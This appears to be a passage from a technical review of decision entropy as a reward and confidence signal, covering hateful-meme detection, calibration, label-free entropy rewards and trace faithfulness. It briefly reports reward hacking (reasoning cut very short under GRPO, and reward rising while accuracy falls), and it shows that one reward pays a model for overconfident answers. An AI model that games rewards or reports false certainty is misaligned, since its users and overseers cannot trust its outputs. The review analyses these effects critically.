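The 7B system also beat RA-HMD, the best previous detector that doesn't produce explanations, which scored 80.2 on HatefulMemes. The gains on detailed labels were larger, with F1 rising from 61.2 to 75.6 for attack types and from 64.5 to 77.2 for targets.

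A lower CDE did not always come with better detection. On HatefulMemes, the 3B ExPO-HM model and the 7B GRPO model had nearly the same F1 (74.7 and 74.5), but their CDEs were 0.16 and 0.26.

ExPO-HM differs from the baseline in its warmup, curriculum and reward. To separate their effects, Mei and colleagues added the components one at a time to the 7B model on HatefulMemes. GPT-4o mini rated from 0 to 10 how closely each explanation matched the human one.

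| Training | F1 | Judge score | CDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 74.5 | 5.2 | 0.263 |
| + policy manual | 75.8 | 5.6 | 0.092 |
| + curriculum | 78.4 | 5.8 | 0.056 |
| + CDE reward | 81.1 | 6.2 | 0.026 |

The last row shows the effect of adding the CDE reward, which raised F1 by 2.7 points and the judge score by 0.4 points. CDE had fallen from 0.263 to 0.056 before training included this reward, which accounts for 87% of its total fall. Learning the policy and practising on detailed categories had already made the model much more decisive.

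The 2.7-point gain is promising but not conclusive. On 1,000 test memes, the difference between two accuracies near 80% has a standard error of about 1.8 points if we treat the results as independent. Testing both models on the same memes usually reduces that error, but the ablation has no error bars. The reward also depended on the warmup. When Mei and colleagues applied the curriculum and CDE reward without it, F1 was 73.3 and the judge score was 5.2, no better than the GRPO baseline.

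The gain is also not evidence for entropy alone, because the reward uses the correct label to decide whether confidence is good or bad. For a yes-or-no question, the entropy and the correctness of the likelier answer together determine the probability of the right answer. The CDE reward therefore gives the model more detailed feedback about the label than a plain right-or-wrong reward does. A reward based directly on the probability of the correct answer might work just as well. Finding out what entropy contributes would require comparing the CDE reward with that reward and with one that lowers entropy without labels, but the ablation includes neither.

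Mei and colleagues also checked whether the CDE reward reduced the entropy of the model's whole output. The entropy stayed comparable to that of GRPO without the reward, which they attribute to the reward acting only on the decision. That explanation is incomplete because GRPO applies a response's reward to all of its tokens, including the trace, so rewarding decisive answers can also make some traces more common and others rarer. In their tuning, a lower threshold below 0.05 or an upper threshold of 0.25 did reduce output entropy. The default settings seem to avoid this, but the range of interpretations could still have changed while total entropy stayed stable.

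### Confidence in right and wrong decisions

If CDE reflected the quality of reasoning, it should be lower when the model is right. Mei and colleagues compared the two cases for the 7B model on the HatefulMemes validation set:

| Training | Mean entropy, right decisions | Mean entropy, wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO baseline | 0.278 | 0.226 |
| ExPO-HM | 0.019 | 0.048 |

The baseline model was slightly more certain when it was wrong, which is the reverse of what the argument for CDE predicts. Choosing its lowest-entropy decisions would therefore probably not have helped a moderator find the right ones. Mei and colleagues describe this as weaker separation, although the separation is in the wrong direction.

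The expected order appears in ExPO-HM, whose training used labels to reward it. This shows that a model can learn to be less certain about its mistakes, including on memes outside the training set, but not that low entropy indicates a right decision in a model without such training.

ExPO-HM also became much more certain about its mistakes than the baseline. Its average entropy on wrong decisions is 0.048, about a fifth of the baseline's 0.226 and below the 0.1 threshold at which the reward starts to penalize confident mistakes. If every wrong decision had an entropy of 0.048 bits, the model would put more than 99% of the probability on the wrong answer each time. The true distribution is probably more mixed, with many near-certain mistakes and a few uncertain ones, but training did not produce the entropy above 0.5 that the reward favours for wrong answers.

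The reward itself may explain why. Suppose the model cannot distinguish between memes of a certain kind, and human annotators labelled 60% of them hateful. A calibrated model would answer yes with probability 0.6. If it samples its answers accordingly, it is right 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. Its accuracy reward averages 0.52, and its CDE reward averages 0.48 × 0.2, or 0.096, for a total of 0.616. If it instead answers yes with probability 0.99, it is right 59.8% of the time, and the total is

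0.598 + 0.598 × 0.2 − 0.402 × 0.05 = 0.698

Before GRPO rescales the rewards, the model gets a higher expected reward by claiming near-certainty than by reporting its real chance of being right. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if honest probabilities give the best expected score. The combined accuracy and CDE reward is not proper because its penalty for confident mistakes is too small.

### Calibration and the Brier bound

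Mei and colleagues nevertheless argue that the CDE reward improves calibration. They report expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score, the average squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer. Lower is better for both.

| Training | 3B ECE | 3B Brier | 7B ECE | 7B Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.525 | 0.590 | 0.301 | 0.335 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.486 | 0.534 | 0.234 | 0.282 |
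| GRPO | 0.394 | 0.441 | 0.221 | 0.287 |
| ExPO-HM | 0.232 | 0.283 | 0.160 | 0.214 |

The improvement is consistent, but these figures compare complete training methods, so the policy manual and curriculum may account for part of it. Greater accuracy also improves both scores. If a model is almost always near-certain, its ECE is close to its error rate. From GRPO to ExPO-HM, the 7B model's ECE fell by 0.061 while its F1 on HatefulMemes rose by 6.6 points, so better detection could explain most of the change. The 3B model's ECE fell by 0.162 while its F1 rose by 11.3 points, which makes a real improvement in calibration more plausible for that model.

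A model that always gives both answers a probability of 50% has a Brier score of 0.25. The 3B ExPO-HM model did worse, at 0.283. Of the models in the table, only the 7B ExPO-HM model did better than 0.25.

Mei and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the Brier score of an ideal model that fully maximizes the CDE reward. This model gives the correct answer a probability of at least 0.987 when it is right. When it is wrong, its entropy is at least 0.5 bits, so the correct answer still has a probability of at least 0.110. The squared differences from 1 are at most 0.013² and 0.89², which gives

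Brier ≤ (share right) × 0.0002 + (share wrong) × 0.792

At 50% accuracy, the bound is 0.40. The proof is correct, but 0.40 is a weak guarantee because always guessing 50% scores 0.25. The bound falls below 0.25 only when accuracy exceeds about 68%.

The bound also fails to describe the trained model. If the 7B model's accuracy was close to its F1 of 81.1%, the bound on its Brier score would be about 0.15, but the measured score was 0.214. A score above the bound means that the model does not meet the proof's assumptions, as its near-certain mistakes also suggest.

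### Does CDE track the quality of explanations?

The main evidence that CDE measures reasoning quality is its correlation with the judge's scores. Across 60 data points, Mei and colleagues found a Pearson correlation of −0.78, so lower CDE tended to come with better-rated explanations.

Each of the 60 data points is a whole training run rather than a single meme, and the runs cover the study's various training setups with three random seeds each. Larger models and better training can lower CDE and improve explanations at the same time, even if CDE and explanation quality are unrelated from one meme to the next. Two models with the same CDE (0.32) also had different judge scores: 3.8 for the 3B model trained with GRPO and 4.9 for a 7B model trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Testing whether CDE can identify poor explanations would require correlating it with ratings of individual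 explanations from one model.

The judge's scores also partly reflect detection accuracy. All 246 memes with human explanations are hateful, and the judge's input includes the model's verdict as well as its explanation. If the model labels one of these memes benign, its explanation will usually give reasons the meme is harmless, which contradicts the human explanation. Any training that leads the model to label more hateful memes correctly should therefore raise the scores.

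The improvement in the explanations looks more solid. ExPO-HM beat the GRPO baseline with all five language models that Mei and colleagues used as judges, and on a measure of textual similarity that needs no judge. Three people also rated each explanation's helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the average rose from 1.6 for the baseline to 2.2 for ExPO-HM. A 2 means that a moderator could use the explanation only after major edits. The annotators found that the decision followed from the explanation in 100% of cases, compared with 96% for the baseline. This measures only consistency, since a wrong decision can follow from a wrong explanation. The human ratings compare the full system with the baseline, so they do not isolate the effect of the CDE reward.

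### Later work with labelled rewards

A later system detects hateful memes more accurately without a CDE reward. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7B model in three stages. They first taught it background knowledge about the memes, then trained it to output labels directly, and finally trained it again on memes it classified with low confidence. The model reached F1 scores of 83.4 on HatefulMemes, 83.1 on MAMI and 80.3 on PrideMM.

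Xu and colleagues argue that learning to explain and to classify at the same time makes a model worse at both. In their experiments, fine-tuning on explanations plus labels gave an F1 of 70.9 on HatefulMemes, compared with 75.2 for labels alone. These results challenge ExPO-HM as a whole, but Xu and colleagues did not test the CDE reward. They list the same F1 scores for ExPO-HM that Mei and colleagues published, and their own model decides without first writing a trace, so CDE does not apply to it. They did use decision confidence to choose training examples. With the 7B model, training on memes whose likelier label had a probability below 60% raised F1 from 81.8 to 83.4.

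*Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) reports that GRPO training on ArMeme, a set of Arabic memes, shortened the reasoning to very short texts, and interprets this as reward hacking. By contrast, Mei and colleagues' curriculum lengthened the average response from 28 to 52 tokens.

Several rewards outside meme detection also combine entropy with correctness, but in different ways. The reward in *From Meta-Thought to Execution* (2026) adds α × exp(−H) for a right answer and subtracts β × exp(−H) for a wrong one, where H is an entropy measure and α and β are positive constants. As with the CDE reward, confidence increases both the reward for right answers and the penalty for wrong ones. But an uncertain wrong answer still gets a penalty, though a smaller one than a confident wrong answer, whereas Mei and colleagues give it a bonus.

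*ERR+* (2026) rewards drops in entropy during the trace instead of low entropy at the decision. A trace earns this bonus only if its final answer is correct, because otherwise a model could learn to write plausible but wrong traces with the right entropy pattern. To shorten reasoning, *PEAR* (2025) lowers entropy in the trace but preserves or even encourages it in the final answer, which is almost the opposite of what the CDE reward does.

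### Rewards that lower entropy without labels

If we remove the correct labels from the CDE reward and reward only low entropy, a model that answers yes to every meme with complete certainty gets the highest possible reward. Its CDE is zero, but on a balanced test set its accuracy is 50% and its F1 is 33. Under the labelled reward, the same model would get an average reward of 0.575 from accuracy and CDE together, less than the 0.6 it would get by answering yes or no with equal probability.

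Nevertheless, training on confidence alone can improve a model, at least for a while. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, rewarded low average token entropy over the whole response. Their method, RENT, uses no correct answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as percentages of correct answers, were:

| Training | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
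|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 11.0 |
| Reward for answer format only | 91.3 | 77.4 | 15.6 |
| Random rewards | 91.0 | 77.4 | 15.6 |
| RENT | 91.1 | 82.3 | 27.0 |

On the two harder benchmarks, the gains clearly exceed those from formatting or random rewards. For MATH500 and AIME, however, Prabhudesai and colleagues trained the model on the test problems, without the answers, so the results show adaptation to those problems. The advantage also varied between models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, RENT scored slightly below the format reward on both GSM8K and AIME.

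RENT's reward covers both the trace and the decision, and the trace has far more tokens. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that accuracy correlated most with confidence in the last few tokens, especially the final answer, and little with confidence in early tokens. This supports focusing on the decision, but only for models and problems where confidence already tends to accompany correctness. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) uses only the model's confidence in its final-answer tokens.

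He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain why such rewards can both help and harm. They analyse a related label-free method, which samples several answers and rewards those that agree with the majority. Let p be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training fully optimized this reward, the new probability would be

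p_new = p × exp(1/β) / [p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p]

With β = 1 and p = 0.6, the probability rises to 0.80 after one such round and 0.92 after two. The formula does not include the correct answer, so a wrong majority grows just as fast as a right one. Real updates move the probability only part of this distance, but He and colleagues prove that the model converges on the majority answer if that answer stays the same and its probability keeps rising. They extend the analysis to rewards for confidence and low entropy.

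In an experiment that rewarded low trajectory entropy, He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, for 100 rounds each. On three problems, training changed whether the model's most probable answer was right. On the other 22, it mostly made the model surer of the answer it already preferred. Training on one problem could still help with another. In a follow-up, training on any one of six problems led the model to correct its answers to two unseen problems, even though the rewarded answers to those six were mostly wrong.

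Longer training on a large dataset eventually made the model worse. With majority voting, the model at first matched one trained on correct answers, but then its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings, this happened after about 1,000 steps. Other rewards also failed. Rewarding the total probability of the response produced very short answers, and rewarding low average entropy produced repetitive text, because repeated words are easy to predict.

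The number of training problems also matters. He and colleagues found that training stayed stable with up to 128 problems but consistently failed with 512 or more. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation based on the parameters that problems share. In a simplified model with two possible answers and three samples per problem, the average push on a problem's log-odds is

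F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the probability of one of the answers. The push always favours the likelier answer. When there are many problems, each gets only a small share of the training, so its own preference strengthens slowly. But a shared parameter, such as a general bias towards yes, receives a push from every problem at once. While most answers are still uncertain (p between about 0.21 and 0.79), a small shared bias can grow until it overrides the individual preferences. Every problem then gets the same answer, with full confidence.

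A natural remedy is to reward varied answers across a batch of problems while still rewarding certainty on each problem. In Ding's experiments with a small transformer, this stopped the model from favouring one answer overall. But the shared drift then took another form that left the overall mix of answers balanced, and accuracy still fell.

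## Does low decision entropy mean the decision is right?

In the hateful-meme study, the baseline model was slightly more certain about its wrong decisions than its right ones. This result comes from one model on one task. Most of the other evidence comes from math problems and questions about images, and much of it concerns entropy measured while the model is still writing.

### Entropy along the trace

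Let e≤k stand for the first k steps of a trace, where a step is a sentence, a line or a numbered stage. The decision entropy after k steps is

H(d|x, e≤k) = −Σ_d p(d|x, e≤k) log₂ p(d|x, e≤k)

A program can get these probabilities by letting the model carry on reasoning from step k many times over and counting the decisions it reaches. At k = 0 this gives the marginal decision entropy, and after the last step it gives the per-trace decision entropy. Alternatively, the program can force an early answer by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning, followed by a cue such as "The final answer is". At k = 0 this gives the no-trace decision entropy instead. (Researchers also use forced answers to test faithfulness.)

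The choice affects what a falling curve means. If the model carries on reasoning, the entropy averaged over all its traces cannot rise with k, because extra information cannot increase average uncertainty, so a downward slope is not evidence that the answers are right. With forced answers, even the average can rise. For example, a model might answer "no" to a meme with 99% probability when it has to answer at once (0.081 bits). It might then drop to 60% after noticing that a word in the caption could be a slur (0.971 bits), and return to 99% by the end.

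Guo tracked entropy through solutions to MATH, a set of competition problems in seven subjects. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the solutions, and a separate inspector model, Qwen3-8B, scored the reference answer after each step. Average entropy fell early and steeply for correct solutions. For incorrect ones, it usually stayed flat or rose in the harder subjects. In the easier subjects it could also fall, but it stayed higher than for correct solutions. Incorrect solutions were also longer.

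The CDE in these curves comes from the inspector's probabilities, not from those of the models that wrote the solutions. The inspector was predicting the tokens of the correct answer, whatever the solution had concluded, which could explain part of the gap. Suppose a solution concludes 1/12 and the reference answer is 2/11. After the "2", the text contradicts the solution, and the inspector may well become less certain about the remaining tokens. A correct solution creates no such conflict. The score may therefore partly detect a mismatch with the answer key, which isn't available when the model is in use.

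Guo also computed the average surprisal of the reference answer's tokens. It did not differ consistently between right and wrong solutions, and was often lower after wrong ones. This is hard to explain, because a solution that ends in the right answer should make that answer easy to predict, and it is a reason to be cautious about the inspector's probabilities in general.

In *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, Zhao (2026) measured uncertainty without the answer key by having a model complete its own partial solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote one solution to each of 300 GSM8K problems. After each step, Zhao sampled five completions and computed the plug-in entropy of their final answers. A solution counted as monotone if this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Of the 221 monotone solutions, 68.8% were correct, compared with 46.8%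 of the other 79.

Monotone is a looser condition than steadily falling, because a solution whose five completions agree at every step has zero entropy throughout and still counts as monotone. The monotone group therefore probably includes many easy problems that the model could solve before it wrote anything. The total fall in entropy did not predict correctness (right solutions lost 0.59 nats on average and wrong ones lost 0.68), perhaps because easy problems have little entropy to lose. However, when Zhao controlled for agreement among three full runs, question length and solution length, the odds ratio fell only from 2.50 to about 2.37, so difficulty, at least as measured this way, does not explain the gap.

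The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Three runs with different random seeds gave gaps between 5.2 and 13.8 points, all smaller than the original 21.9. On the full GSM8K test set of 1,319 problems, the gap was 11.5 points (93.2% against 81.7%). Overall accuracy there was about 90%, compared with 63% in the 300-problem test, so something besides the number of problems must have changed. On the harder MATH-500, the gap was 33.3 points (63.7% against 30.4%).

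The study's most relevant result for CDE is the rank correlation between low entropy at the last step and correctness, which was only 0.09. This final entropy is a five-sample estimate of the per-trace decision entropy. Keeping the 221 solutions with the lowest final entropy raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.2%. However, five samples give only a coarse estimate, since an answer with a probability of 0.95 gives five identical completions 77% of the time. Accuracy was higher, at 70.6%, when Zhao ranked problems by the agreement among three full runs and kept the same share. The three runs used about 830 tokens per problem, while the monotonicity test needed about 1,500.

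A trained classifier can extract more information from the curve. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* summarized each trace with 30 features, such as the slope of the uncertainty and its average in the early, middle and late parts. A logistic regression trained on these features predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.727 and 0.807 on GSM8K, depending on the model. For the best model, the first 300 tokens were almost as informative as the whole trace. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, the range was 0.519 to 0.799, so for some models the predictions were barely better than chance. Uncertainty about the next token of the trace predicted correctness slightly better than uncertainty about the final answer did.

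### Stopping when the answer settles

A program that saves computation by ending the reasoning early needs less from entropy than one that detects errors. It only has to know whether further reasoning would change the answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, insert the end-of-thinking marker and the words "Final answer:" after each paragraph of the trace, then compute the entropy of the next token. This takes about as long as generating one extra token. Their program keeps a running mean M and a running variance V of this entropy, h:

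M ← (1 − α)M + αh

V ← (1 − α)V + α(h − M)²

With α = 0.2, the variance mainly reflects the last five paragraphs. The program stops the reasoning once the variance falls below a threshold. On MATH-500 and AIME 2025, this cut token use by 12 to 22% without reducing accuracy. One model can compute the entropy while another does the reasoning. For example, the entropy from a local model with 4 billion parameters could determine when to stop Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

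The entropy of a single token can leave out uncertainty about the rest of the answer. If a tokenizer splits numbers into digits, a model that divides all its probability between 25 and 27 has zero entropy at the first digit. By the chain rule, the entropy of the first token cannot exceed that of the whole answer.

The rule also measures stability, not correctness, so it can stop a trace that has settled on a wrong answer as early as one that has settled on the right answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the entropy often failed to settle when the model could not solve the question, and the reasoning ran to the 10,000-token limit. This wastes computation, but it suggests that unsettled entropy can be a sign that the model can't solve the question. Wang and colleagues report savings on GPQA only for questions the model eventually solved, so their figures don't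 show how often the rule would stop at a confident mistake.

### Why falling entropy need not mean progress

As in toy model A, answer entropy can fall without the right answer becoming more likely. In the milder version that Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues use for their proof, one step moves the right answer's probability from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits in both cases, but the right answer's log-probability falls by 0.737 bits on average.

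To rule out such cases, they add a condition, the stepwise informativeness assumption. Write δₖ for the fall in answer entropy at step k, and Δₖ for the gain in the log-probability of the right answer at that step. The assumption is

E[Δₖ | δₖ > 0] > 0

where E is an average over problems and over the model's own traces. In words, whenever a step reduces the entropy, the right answer gains on average. The assumption places no restriction on steps that leave the entropy unchanged or raise it.

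The losses have to occur in these other steps. The earlier argument about averages of logarithms showed that the right answer's log-probability cannot rise on average over all steps if the probabilities come from the model's own continuations. The assumption can still hold. For example, the right answer might start at a probability of 0.8, and the next step might raise it to 0.95 with probability ⅔ or lower it to 0.5 with probability ⅓. The entropy starts at 0.722 bits. When it falls to 0.286 bits, the right answer gains 0.248 bits of log-probability, and when it rises to 1 bit, the right answer loses 0.678 bits.

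If the model has the same preferences but its favourite answer is wrong, the right answer starts at a probability of 0.2 and moves to 0.05 or 0.5. Every entropy is the same as before, but when entropy falls, the right answer's log-probability now drops by 2 bits. With two possible answers, the assumption therefore comes close to requiring that the model usually favours the right answer already, which can't be checked from entropy measurements alone.

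### How the link depends on training

Testing the assumption directly would take too many samples, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues measured a related correlation in sixteen models. At regular points along each trace they sampled 16 continuations, which gave them both the answer entropy and the surprisal of the right answer. They then correlated the two within each trace. A positive value means that the right answer tended to become more probable as the model became more certain. The benchmarks were GSM8K, SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science questions) and the algebra part of MATH. Nine of the sixteen models show the pattern:

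| Model | Training | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Base | −0.53 | 0.17 | −0.21 | −0.56 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Instruction-tuned | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Base | −0.30 | 0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Instruction-tuned | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Base | −0.32 | 0.34 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
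| Qwen2.5-14B | Base | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-7B | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

A base model is trained only to predict text, while an instruction-tuned model is also trained on example responses. The full set includes six models in both versions, and instruction tuning raised the correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. In a separate experiment, training the base version of Gemma-2-2B on worked GSM8K solutions raised the correlation from negative to positive. The content of the trace also matters, since shuffling the tokens of the partial traces lowered the correlation to about zero or below in all four models tested.

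There is much less evidence about reinforcement learning. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues conclude that models optimized for reasoning have the strongest alignment, but they tested only one such model. The larger, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-14B had a higher correlation than that model on all four benchmarks. Qwen2.5 is also an exception to the claim that base models lack alignment.

The reasoning model's −0.77 on MATH is the lowest value in the study, and the length limit could be responsible. Generation stopped after 600 tokens, and every continuation without a readable answer counted as the same "null" answer. If a model with long traces reaches the limit in all 16 continuations, the measured entropy and the right answer's share are both zero. Further along the trace, some continuations finish in time and both values rise, which gives a negative correlation.

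Accuracy affects the correlation almost by definition. If the right answer is already the most probable one, becoming more certain usually means giving it more probability. A model that got better at mathematics would therefore have a higher correlation even if nothing else about its entropy had changed. This fits the results, in which larger models and easier benchmarks generally had higher correlations. This dependence on accuracy also makes entropy less useful as a warning, because it is least reliable where the model makes the most mistakes.

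### Confidence after reasoning and agreement across runs

*The Cost of Reasoning* compared confidence scores on image questions, with and without a reasoning trace. OK-VQA requires outside knowledge about a picture, MathVista has math problems with figures, and MMMU-Pro-Vision has expert-level multiple-choice questions. Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog and serves as a control, because reasoning should help little there. The researchers tested four models with and without a prompt to reason, plus a version of one of them trained to reason, and sampled ten responses per input.

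The paper evaluates confidence scores mainly by the prediction rejection ratio. To compute it, a program discards answers one at a time, starting with the least confident, and tracks the error rate among the rest. The ratio is the improvement over random discarding divided by the improvement a perfect ranking would achieve. A ratio of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance.

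One of the confidence scores is an estimate of CDE, although the paper calls it Monte Carlo sequence entropy. It averages the surprisal of the ten sampled answers, each given its own trace. Without reasoning, the same formula estimates the no-trace decision entropy. Another score, agreement, is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one, which roughly tracks the marginal decision entropy H(d|x). Both scores use the same ten responses. The rejection ratios for Qwen3-VL-8B were:

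| Dataset | Answer surprisal, no reasoning | Answer surprisal, reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.645 | 0.185 | 0.525 | 0.264 |
| OK-VQA | 0.515 | 0.322 | 0.436 | 0.478 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.447 | 0.315 | 0.107 | 0.434 |
| MathVista | 0.440 | 0.279 | 0.345 | 0.684 |

With reasoning, surprisal predicted errors less well on every dataset, even where accuracy improved. On MathVista, for example, majority-vote accuracy rose from 64.1% to 73.6%. Scores based on a single response, such as the probability of the answer or the entropy of its tokens, also predicted errors less well after reasoning.

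The reversal also appears in the other models. Without reasoning, surprisal had a higher rejection ratio than agreement in all 16 combinations of model and dataset. With reasoning, agreement was higher in 16 of 20. The widest gap was on MathVista for the version trained to reason, where surprisal scored 0.036 and agreement 0.767. The same model also produced one of the four exceptions, on MMMU-Pro-Vision, where surprisal scored 0.556 and agreement 0.455.

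The second route through the chain rule explains why the order can reverse:

H(d|x) = H(d|e,x) + I(e;d|x)

When the model answers without a reasoning trace, all ten answers come from the same distribution. Surprisal uses the model's probabilities directly, while counting ten answers estimates them only roughly. With a trace, surprisal measures CDE, the first term on the right. Agreement among the answers also reflects the mutual information, because it depends on whether different traces lead to different answers.

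Toy models A and B, for example, both have a CDE of 0.081 bits, so ranking by CDE cannot separate them. A's traces lead to opposite verdicts while B's do not, and only the marginal decision entropy reflects this difference.

By the equation, H(d|x) includes a part that CDE leaves out, but that part does not necessarily help to find errors. If a model misidentifies a dog the same way in every run, CDE and H(d|x) are both low. On the pet photographs, which test plain recognition, agreement ranked errors worse with reasoning than without it for every model. Reasoning did not worsen the ranking on the three datasets that call for knowledge or reasoning.

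Reasoning also made agreement better calibrated. Agreement's expected calibration error fell in all 16 combinations that had a no-reasoning baseline, while the error for the answer's probability rose in 13. Agreement could still be badly overconfident. For Qwen3-VL-8B on MMMU-Pro-Vision, its error was 0.336 even after the improvement.

### Masking the answer in the trace

*The Cost of Reasoning* attributes the loss to implicit answer conditioning, meaning that once the model has settled on an answer in its trace, the answer tokens are easy to predict. One piece of evidence is that the probability of the model's final answer rose at nearly the same rate along right and wrong traces on MathVista. Longer traces tended to have lower confidence, so trace length does not explain the rise. On OK-VQA, confidence was also higher when the trace mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers.

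The masking experiment tested this more directly. The researchers took traces that contained the model's final answer, replaced every occurrence of it with a mask, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. As a control, they masked an equal number of random tokens. The answers did not change, so accuracy stayed the same. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the rejection ratios of the answer's probability were:

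| Condition | OK-VQA | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Full trace | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

Masking the answer recovered 94% of the loss on OK-VQA but only 21% on MathVista. OK-VQA traces average only about 49 tokens, so without the answer they may do little more than describe the picture, and the model's confidence returns to roughly what it was without reasoning. On MathVista, a calculation can determine its result without stating it. For example, a masked 25 is still easy to predict after "12 + 13 =". Masking also tests only the most explicit form of conditioning, and it gives the model an unusual text to continue.

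The effect is most extreme when a model reasons and answers repeatedly in one conversation. On 200 MathVista questions, this pushed the probability of Qwen3-VL-8B's answer almost to 1 without making the model more accurate. If the model simply repeats its first answer, its answers vary as much between separate conversations as before, so H(d|x) stays the same. CDE drops to almost zero, so by the entropy equation, the mutual information rises by the same amount.

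### Asking again after a finished trace

*TrAC* found more useful information in a single trace. Its experiments covered six reasoning models and five mathematics benchmarks, from GSM8K to AIME. After a model had answered, a program added the end-of-thinking marker and the cue "The final answer is" to its reasoning, then had the model generate a new answer of at most 16 tokens by greedy decoding. The new answer matched the original for 87.6% of traces with right answers and 24.7% of those with wrong ones. If 65% of a model's original answers are right, those that match the new answer are right 87% of the time, and those that don't are right 23% of the time.

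These rates do not apply everywhere. In a test of decoding settings with Qwen3-8B on Minerva, a set of technical problems, 30.7% of the original answers were right but 67.4% reappeared. Even if every right answer reappeared, at least 53% of the wrong ones must have too. Pooling may also exaggerate the contrast, because hard benchmarks have more wrong answers and may have less stable answers. The pooled rates correspond to an AUROC of 0.81, but the AUROC averaged 0.751 when calculated separately for each combination of model and benchmark.

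The full method feeds a logistic regression, trained on right and wrong answers, with five features from the repeated question and 27 that describe the token probabilities along the original output. The average AUROCs were:

| Confidence score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Features of the original output only | 0.789 |
| Features of the repeated question only | 0.834 |
| Agreement among eight runs | 0.878 |
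| Full method, one trace | 0.894 |
| Full method plus eight runs | 0.916 |

The full method took 2% longer than generating a single trace, while eight runs took about 2.4 times as long. Voting was slightly ahead on two of the five benchmarks, MATH-500 and Minerva.

### What could reconcile the two results

The findings conflict less than they seem to. In *The Cost of Reasoning*, confidence in the answer after a trace was usually worse than agreement at ranking errors. In *TrAC*, the features of the repeated question, used alone, also did worse than agreement among eight runs. The method did better than voting only when it also used the features of the original output.

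One obvious difference is that *TrAC* uses a trained scoring head, which can learn how much weight to give each feature, while *The Cost of Reasoning* used raw scores. But training on labels doesn't by itself explain the advantage over voting. *TrAC* also tested eight-run voting with a head trained on the same labels, and this version's AUROC was 0.871, slightly below that of the raw vote share.

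The way a program prompts the model for its answer again probably matters more. Answer surprisal measures the probability of the original answer in its original place. If that probability is 0.99 and nothing else changes, prompting again will reproduce the answer about 99% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. *TrAC* changes the context because its cue skips the short explanation that a reasoning model often writes between the end of its thinking and its final answer. An answer that depended on this explanation may not be reproduced. Some mismatches may have other causes, such as a trace that reached the length limit before giving an answer. When the program kept the original answer and only rescored its probability after the trace, the AUROC fell from 0.834 to 0.756.

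Even 0.756 is higher than the comparable result for images. The accuracy and risk figures in *The Cost of Reasoning* imply an AUROC of about 0.62 for answer surprisal on MathVista with Qwen3-VL-8B, and about 0.83 for agreement. The type of task may explain part of the difference between math and images. A mathematical trace contains a derivation, so asking again can reveal that the derivation doesn't support the answer. On an image question, the model may make its mistake when it describes the picture. If it writes in its trace that an object is 3 inches long, it will probably answer 3 inches when asked again, even if the ruler in the photograph is blurred.

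The few results outside mathematics support this explanation. In all five combinations of models with science questions and date puzzles, agreement among eight runs had a higher AUROC than the features of the repeated question, averaging 0.791 against 0.685. These tasks contain no images, so perception cannot be the whole explanation. A fairer comparison would involve asking the image questions again and computing answer surprisal for the mathematical traces without a trained head.

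Asking the question again can still add information to a vote. In the *TrAC* experiments, 7,485 responses came from problems on which all eight runs agreed, and 243 of them (3.2%) were wrong. Vote share cannot rank these responses because it is the same for all of them, but the features of the repeated question had an AUROC of 0.839. Unanimous votes suggest that H(d|x), an upper bound on CDE, is small, but eight votes measure it only coarsely. An answer with a probability of 0.9 wins all eight votes 43% of the time, and its token probabilities can distinguish it from an answer with a probability of 0.999.

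## Does low decision entropy mean the reasoning is faithful?

A confident decision can be right even when the trace is a poor account of why the model made it. Researchers use "faithful" for at least three properties of a trace, and CDE relates to each one differently.

### Coherence, dependence and disclosure

A decision is coherent with its trace if a reader would agree that it follows from the text. It depends on the trace if a different trace would have led to a different decision. A trace discloses the basis of a decision if it includes the factors that mattered. In the earlier example, the model writes about a caption but answers yes because of a flag in the background. Its decision may be coherent with the trace even though the trace never mentions the flag.

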